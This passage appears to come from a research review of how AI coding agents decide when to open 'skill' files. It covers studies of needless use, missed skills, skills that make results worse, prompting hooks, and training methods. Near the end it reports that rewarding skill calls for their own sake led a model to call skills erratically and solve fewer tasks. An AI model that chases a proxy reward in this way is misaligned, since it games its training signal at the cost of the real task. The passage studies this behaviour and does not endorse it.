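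Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. In a separate test by Guo and colleagues, 12 right answers became wrong with a poorly matched skill, but only six of those failures recurred when the researchers repeated the runs.

In SKILL-USE, Han and colleagues tested needless use with 53 tasks that touched on a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure. Many of the requests that misled agents were for a document on a subject the skill covered. The researchers ran six models in Claude Code and found that models that were better at using skills when they needed them tended to be worse at leaving them alone when they didn't.

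That correlation depends on only nine tasks, because all six models made the same choice on the other 44 of the 53. On those nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill seven times, GLM-5.1 twice, and the other three models never. GPT-5.5 therefore opened unneeded skills on five more tasks than GLM-5.1, a difference of about 9 percentage points, but in the main test it opened needed skills 65 percentage points more often. Its greater readiness to open skills seems worthwhile unless a needless opening does several times as much harm as a useful one does good.

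Models can also avoid overusing skills when their only task is to select them. In the selection test by Zhu and colleagues, most models usually picked nothing when no listed skill applied, even when the list included related skills. Agents seem more likely to overuse ordinary tools. *SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a benchmark, *When2Tool*, in which agents often called tools when they already had enough information to answer.

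*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much more needless use of skills. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex. As the collection grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success stayed roughly level (36.4% and 39.3%). But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the skills that agents opened were relevant, even with 1,000 distractors. One possible reason for the difference is that agents in the study by Jiang, Huang and colleagues could search the skills as files, so one command that scanned the whole folder may have counted as opening many of them.

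### When the right skill makes the result worse

The gain in the rule also depends on what the agent does after opening the skill. In the 779 paired SKILL-USE runs described earlier, skills raised task completion only when the Skill-Use score was above about 0.5. Qwen3.6-Max in Codex averaged 0.384 in the runs where it opened the skill. Getting it to open more skills could therefore lower its results, though the paired runs all used Claude Code, not Codex. The link between score and task completion is also only a correlation, since a skill that suits a task badly could lead to both a low score and a poor result.

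Some skills do harm because their content doesn't fit the task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by running Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on the same tasks with different skills and with none. They counted a failure when the agent failed with one skill but passed without it or with another, and a slowdown when both runs passed but the one with the skill used more tokens and more time, at least one of which more than doubled. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures and 182 slowdowns.

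| Problem | Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The agent got part of the task wrong, left it out or ran out of time | 86 |
| Failure | The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| Failure | The agent's software set-up differed from the one used for testing | 13 |
| Failure | The skill should not have applied at all | 2 |
| Slowdown | The skill led to unnecessary steps | 114 |
| Slowdown | The skill's text made each call to the model longer | 46 |
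| Slowdown | The agent had to install or repair other software | 22 |

In one failure, an agent calculating a country's net exports as a percentage of its economy did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. An agent with a different skill got them right. The most common cause of the slowdowns was too much testing and checking, which accounted for 67 cases.

The researchers went looking for these cases, so the counts don't measure how often skills do harm. Only 38 of the 125 failures come from a comparison with a run that had no skill. In the other 87, a different skill would have worked, so they don't show that the agent should have gone without one.

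Only two of these failures came from a skill that was irrelevant to the task, so better judgement about relevance would have prevented few of them. Agents may also be unable to tell from a skill's description whether it will do harm. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the descriptions of opened skills matched the tasks, and found almost the same average similarity for helpful skills (0.721) and harmful ones (0.719). Dong and colleagues (not the group behind SkillBuffBench) suggest that skill writers separate firm requirements from examples and optional steps, so that agents don't treat everything in a skill as required.

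Even so, skills can prevent more failures than they cause. Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify 528 matched pairs of runs. With skills, errors in carrying out or checking the work fell from 197 to 124, while failures from misapplied or ignored guidance, or from outside limits such as time, rose from 19 to 78. Overall, 14 more runs succeeded with skills.

### Making the agent judge each skill

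Whenever the user sends a message, Spence's hook adds an instruction to the context. The agent must list every skill with a yes or no and a reason, open each skill marked yes, and only then start work.

In *How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably*, Spence first tested the hook with Haiku 4.5 in a simulation of Claude Code, running each of five requests ten times. The agent opened all the right skills in 84% of runs with the yes-or-no hook and in 80% with a second hook, which has another model pick the skills in advance. Spence compares these figures with about 50% for a simple reminder, but that number comes from an earlier post. For the new tests, Spence reports the reminder's overall rate as 20%, although its results for the five requests average 40%.

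Each hook did better on a different request. On a request for a web page with a form, which required three skills, the yes-or-no hook succeeded in eight of ten runs and the other hook in none. On a request for code to process a form on the server, the yes-or-no hook succeeded in four of ten runs and the other hook in all ten.

In the second round of Spence's later test, run in the real Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the agent again opened the right skill for 11 of 22 requests without a hook and for all 22 with the yes-or-no hook. It also did so for all 22 in both rounds with the hook that has another model pick the skills. Without a hook, the agent nearly always opened the right skill when the request contained a distinctive term from the skill's subject, and almost never when the user only described a symptom, such as a component that updates too often.

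A harder set of 24 requests included five that needed no skill. Spence reports 18 correct decisions with the yes-or-no hook and 16 with preselection by another model. Separating the five gives the rate of each error:

| Hook | Right skills opened when needed | Skill suggested or opened when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent judges each skill | 13 of 19 (68%) | 0 of 5 |
| Another model picks first | 15 of 19 (79%) | 4 of 5 |

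With the yes-or-no hook, the agent missed slightly more skills but opened no needless ones, so Spence recommends it. But five requests are too few to establish that needless use is rare. An agent that opened a needless skill on 45% of such requests would still avoid doing so on all five about 5% of the time. Spence also didn't run the harder set without a hook, so the test doesn't show how much the hook changed missed or needless use on that set.

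The test conditions were also favourable. Spence gave the agent only the skill tool and stopped each run after one turn or 20 seconds, so the agent couldn't start coding instead. The set-up had four skills, and judging them added about two seconds, so a long list might need narrowing down first.

### Why a general order can backfire

An order such as "always use skills" makes the agent more willing to open every skill on the list but doesn't help it judge which one applies. In the rule, this is like raising every p by the same amount, so needless openings should increase.

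The order could also make an agent miss the right skill more often. The agent can comply by opening any plausible skill and then stop looking. The wrong skill's text may also lead it to a method with no obvious place for the right one. In one of Codeminer42's runs with a general instruction, the agent opened only the wrong skill. No published test seems to have measured both misses and overuse under an order to use skills at every opportunity. Forceful descriptions carry a similar risk if they present every skill on the list as a priority.

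General warnings against overuse have not worked well either. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. A prompt that discouraged unnecessary skill calls cut them from 2.55 to 1.41 per task, but the success rate also fell, from 75.8% to 71.9%. Adding an explicit option to skip barely changed the number of calls, and the success rate fell to 70.3%. These drops are small enough that chance may explain part of them.

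Spence's hook may do better because it has the agent judge each skill separately, with "no" as an acceptable answer. Timing may matter too, judging by the results of Vercel's two wordings.

### Training models to choose

SkillCoach, the system by Zhu and colleagues, trains models on examples of good skill use. For each task, a language model writes a rubric that covers choosing the right skills, following their steps in order and checking the result. The system revises the rubric after comparing it with real runs. It then keeps only runs that complete the task and score at least 0.95 on the rubric, and trains a smaller model to imitate them.

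| Training | Qwen3.5-4B, tasks solved | Qwen3.5-9B, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
| All successful runs | 6% | 18% |
| Successful runs that passed the first rubric | 16% | 28% |
| Successful runs that passed the revised rubric | 24% | 32% |

Choosing which runs to imitate by success alone worked poorly. When the researchers stopped requiring runs to follow a skill's steps, the scores fell to 10% and 16%, so much of the gain probably came from better use of opened skills. They don't report how well the trained models chose skills, so the effect on either error is unknown.

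Chen and colleagues trained agents to decide when to open a skill, and the same method reduced skill use in one model and increased it in another. They stopped a run at a point where the agent might open a skill, then continued it once with the skill and once without. Training favoured the version that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did. In the simulated household, Qwen3-8B went from 2.55 skill calls per task to 0.44, and its success rate rose from 75.8% to 86.7%. On the function-calling benchmark, Qwen3-14B went from 0.73 skill calls to 1.01, and its success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.2%.

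The function-calling model also became more selective about looking things up on factual questions it had not trained on. Its lookup rate fell from 78% to 57% for well-known subjects, but only from 94% to 87% for obscure ones. Its accuracy rose slightly on both. The study doesn't count missed skills directly.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more reward. Some systems reward only the result of the task. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward to train a model to choose skills, use them and write new ones. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) gives no reward for finding a particular skill, because another skill might work just as well.

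*SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can teach poor choices. For each task, the agent saw 16 skills, of which one was correct, five looked relevant but were wrong, and ten were other public skills. A run could count in both middle columns below.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Opened the correct skill | Opened a misleading skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.7% | 8.9% | 28.6% |
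| After initial fine-tuning | 37.9% | 61.8% | 40.8% |
| Then rewarded for results only | 54.3% | 69.6% | 47.0% |
| Or rewarded separately for the choice | 83.9% | 21.8% | 53.2% |

The initial fine-tuning and the reward for results each made the model open more skills of both kinds. A reward that depends only on the result applies equally to everything the model wrote, and the name of the chosen skill is typically 0.14% of that text. In nearly two in five runs where the model opened the correct skill, it did worse than in its other attempts at the same task, so training discouraged a correct choice.

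SkillGate instead rewards the choice of skill separately, and only if the agent opened the correct skill and no others. Telling the fine-tuned model to read only one skill had little effect on either kind of opening. In a smaller comparison, the SkillGate model solved 50.0% of tasks with all 16 skills listed and 52.9% with only the correct one listed, so better selection could add little more.

But every training task had a correct skill, and the reward gave no credit for opening none. Li and colleagues (not the SkillsBench group) acknowledge this limit. Their results show that the model got better at choosing among skills, but not whether it would open none when none helped. They also trained each version only once.

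Rewarding skill use for its own sake is riskier. In another household experiment, Chen and colleagues added a bonus whenever a skill ran without an error. During training, the average number of skill calls per task swung between about 1 and 12. At the last checkpoint, the model solved 59.3% of tasks, compared with 79.7% for one trained without skills.

A harness can also learn when to load skills without changing the model. Guo and colleagues kept a record of past questions answered with and without each skill, and loaded a skill only if it had helped on similar questions. On 160 new questions, they compared this method with asking the model whether to load the skill.

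| Method | Skill loaded | Right answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load the skill | 0% | 81.9% | 856 |
| Ask the model | 98.8% | 91.3% | 1,812 |
| Use the record | 26.3% | 91.3% | 1,189 |

Each additional right answer took about 10,000 tokens when the model decided whether to load the skill and about 3,500 with the record, not counting the tokens spent on deciding or on building the record. With the record, the agent still both underused and overused the skill. It loaded the skill on 15 of the 25 questions where loading it improved the answer or saved tokens, and on 27 others where it did neither.

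The method requires at least a few past tasks for each skill, each run with and without the skill. The researchers used 12, though success levelled off after about six. Running these tasks could be worthwhile for a skill a company uses every day, but a newly installed skill has no record, so the system would leave it unopened.
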